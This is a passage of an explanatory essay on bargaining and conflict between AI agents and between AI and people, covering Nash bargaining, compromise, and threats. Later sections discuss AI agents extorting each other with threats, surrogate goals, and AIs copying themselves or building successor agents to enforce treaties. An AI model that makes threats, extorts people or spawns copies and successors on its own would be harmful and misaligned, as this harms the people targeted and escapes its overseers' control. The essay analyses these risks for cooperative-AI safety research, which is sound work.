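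Agents with square-root utility are a little more careful. Each would accept as little as 20, so either might hold out for 80, but that is worthwhile only if it is at least 58% sure the other will give way. Agents satisfied with 30 have no reason to demand more, so their demands are compatible. For other agents, Clifton suggests fallback commitments, under which clashing demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of a fight.

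Clifton thinks an AI would probably see some downside to fighting, but even a limited taste for conflict narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Such tastes include spite, a liking for risk, and what Clifton calls unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Having few material needs doesn't make an unforgiving agent safe, because it may insist on that settlement for other reasons.

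### Compromise instead of winner-takes-all

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first advanced AI and, through it, the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has an even chance of winning, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

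The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals. They would start with those the ecologists care about least, such as most insects, and keep some of every kind. If the ecologists consider this 60% as good as victory, each side gets 60 for certain. The gain comes from diminishing utility, because each side can secure what matters most to it first.

People who want very little gain the most from compromise. Someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself has almost no chance of winning the whole future, but a tiny guaranteed share would give her that. Tomasik acknowledges that an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples may gain nothing from compromise if both have linear utility, though they could still trade if they needed different materials. He also accepts that power determines the terms, because each side must get at least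 what it could expect from fighting, whether or not that is fair.

Compromise is less common than its benefits would suggest. Tomasik cites a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support, but he knew of no organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about the result. These explanations suggest that people must recognise a mutual gain and care about it before they will compromise.

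### What a cautious agent pays

When many deals are acceptable to both sides, they need a way to choose one. Under John Nash's solution, the agents choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what the agent would have without an agreement. In Tomasik's example, if the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, this rule would give them about 89 and the welfarists about 33, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting.

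Now suppose that A has linear utility, B has square-root utility, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A receives x of the 100 units, the product of their gains is

x × √(100 − x).

This is largest when x is twice 100 − x. A therefore gets two thirds of the stock and B gets one third, although they are equally powerful. Two agents with linear utility would split it evenly, as would two with square-root utility. B gets less because its first few units matter most to it, so it has more to fear from a breakdown in bargaining. If the alternative to a deal is an even fight that destroys 20 units, A still gets about 61.5.

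If B instead wanted no more than 30, it would get 30 and A would get 70. B's share would be the smallest in any of these examples, but B would have everything it wanted.

A cautious agent therefore tends to get a worse deal when the other side is less cautious. A company might prefer a linear agent to bargain for it, even though linear agents are more willing to risk a fight when unsure of an opponent's strength. People would tend to get the worse side of a bargain with a linear AI, while an AI trained to be risk-averse in resources would usually leave them more.

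A side's payoff without a deal can matter more than its attitude to risk. Suppose both sides have linear utility, but one could secure 80 of the 100 units alone while the other would get nothing. If x is the stronger side's share, the product (x − 80) × (100 − x) is largest at x = 90, so the weaker side gets 10 instead of 50. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies Nash's solution to people and AI, without assuming that they literally negotiate. It examines the hope that people will keep their bargaining power because AI systems will keep needing what people supply. An AI that could do everything for itself would have little reason to offer people a good deal.

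### Threats

An agent can end up worse off by dealing with another agent than if the two had never met. Suppose A and B each own 50 units, and trading brings each of them to 60. A can also spend 5 units to make something that B hates as much as losing 100. If A commits itself to doing this unless B hands over 30 units, B will hand them over and be left with 30, which is 20 less than it started with. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A ends up with 55 and B with −40, so both do worse than if they had only traded.

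In an example from Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Decent agents who make no threats may also lose resources to extortion. Forethought says that it has not studied the problem in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them.

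Limited wants protect an agent against some threats but not others. An agent satisfied with 30 units can give up any beyond that without losing anything it values. But the AI with exponential utility that hated red paperclips would give up almost anything to avoid 2,000 of them, so training an AI to be cautious in this way could make it very easy to extort.

Clifton describes a partial remedy called a surrogate goal. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. An extortionist could then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same payment, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This limits the damage, but the AI may still pay.

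### Inspection and binding promises

AI systems might overcome some of these problems in ways that people can't. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what a bargain requires. If the Japanese and Russian general staffs could have done this in 1904, their copies could have agreed on the odds of a war without revealing any plan of attack. Markets for information have the same underlying problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that buyers want to check information before paying for it, but no longer need to buy it once they have seen it. A copy that reports one agreed fact and then disappears would avoid this.

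The two AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example where B is about to grow stronger, they could give the successor control of both the 100 units and B's new data centre, so that B could no longer abandon the 60–40 split. Clifton cites a result showing that agents always have an efficient settlement available if they can reveal information on agreed conditions and commit themselves fully. They could still fail to reach it by making incompatible demands.

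These abilities may arrive too late. An early AI might be able to start a destructive war before it can design a trustworthy successor or understand another AI's workings. Making itself more transparent could also take time and let a rival overtake it. If an agent's advantage lasts one day, a treaty that takes a week to build won't help it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make nearly unbreakable contracts possible, but dangerous shifts in power could come earlier.

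Partial progress could make things worse, because an AI whose promises are more credible can also make more credible threats. Accurate information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became readier for war in 1939 as it grew more confident that it could not accept what Hitler wanted. Similarly, if A inspected B and found that B was greedy, doubt would no longer hold A back from fighting.

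Inspection between people and an AI would also be one-sided. People may learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, but they can't give it copies of themselves to examine. The AI would have to judge their promises by their record and by the institutions that enforce them.

Some agents may be too complicated to inspect. Clifton notes that a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Distance also makes inspection harder. Tomasik calculates that messages from the edge of our supercluster would take about 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and nothing would stop agents in a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check on them. He suggests settling every faction in every galaxy so that they can watch each other locally. The factions could also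 agree on a division before the first probes leave, but the agreement would last only if their goals stayed the same for billions of years, which Tomasik expects to be very hard to ensure.
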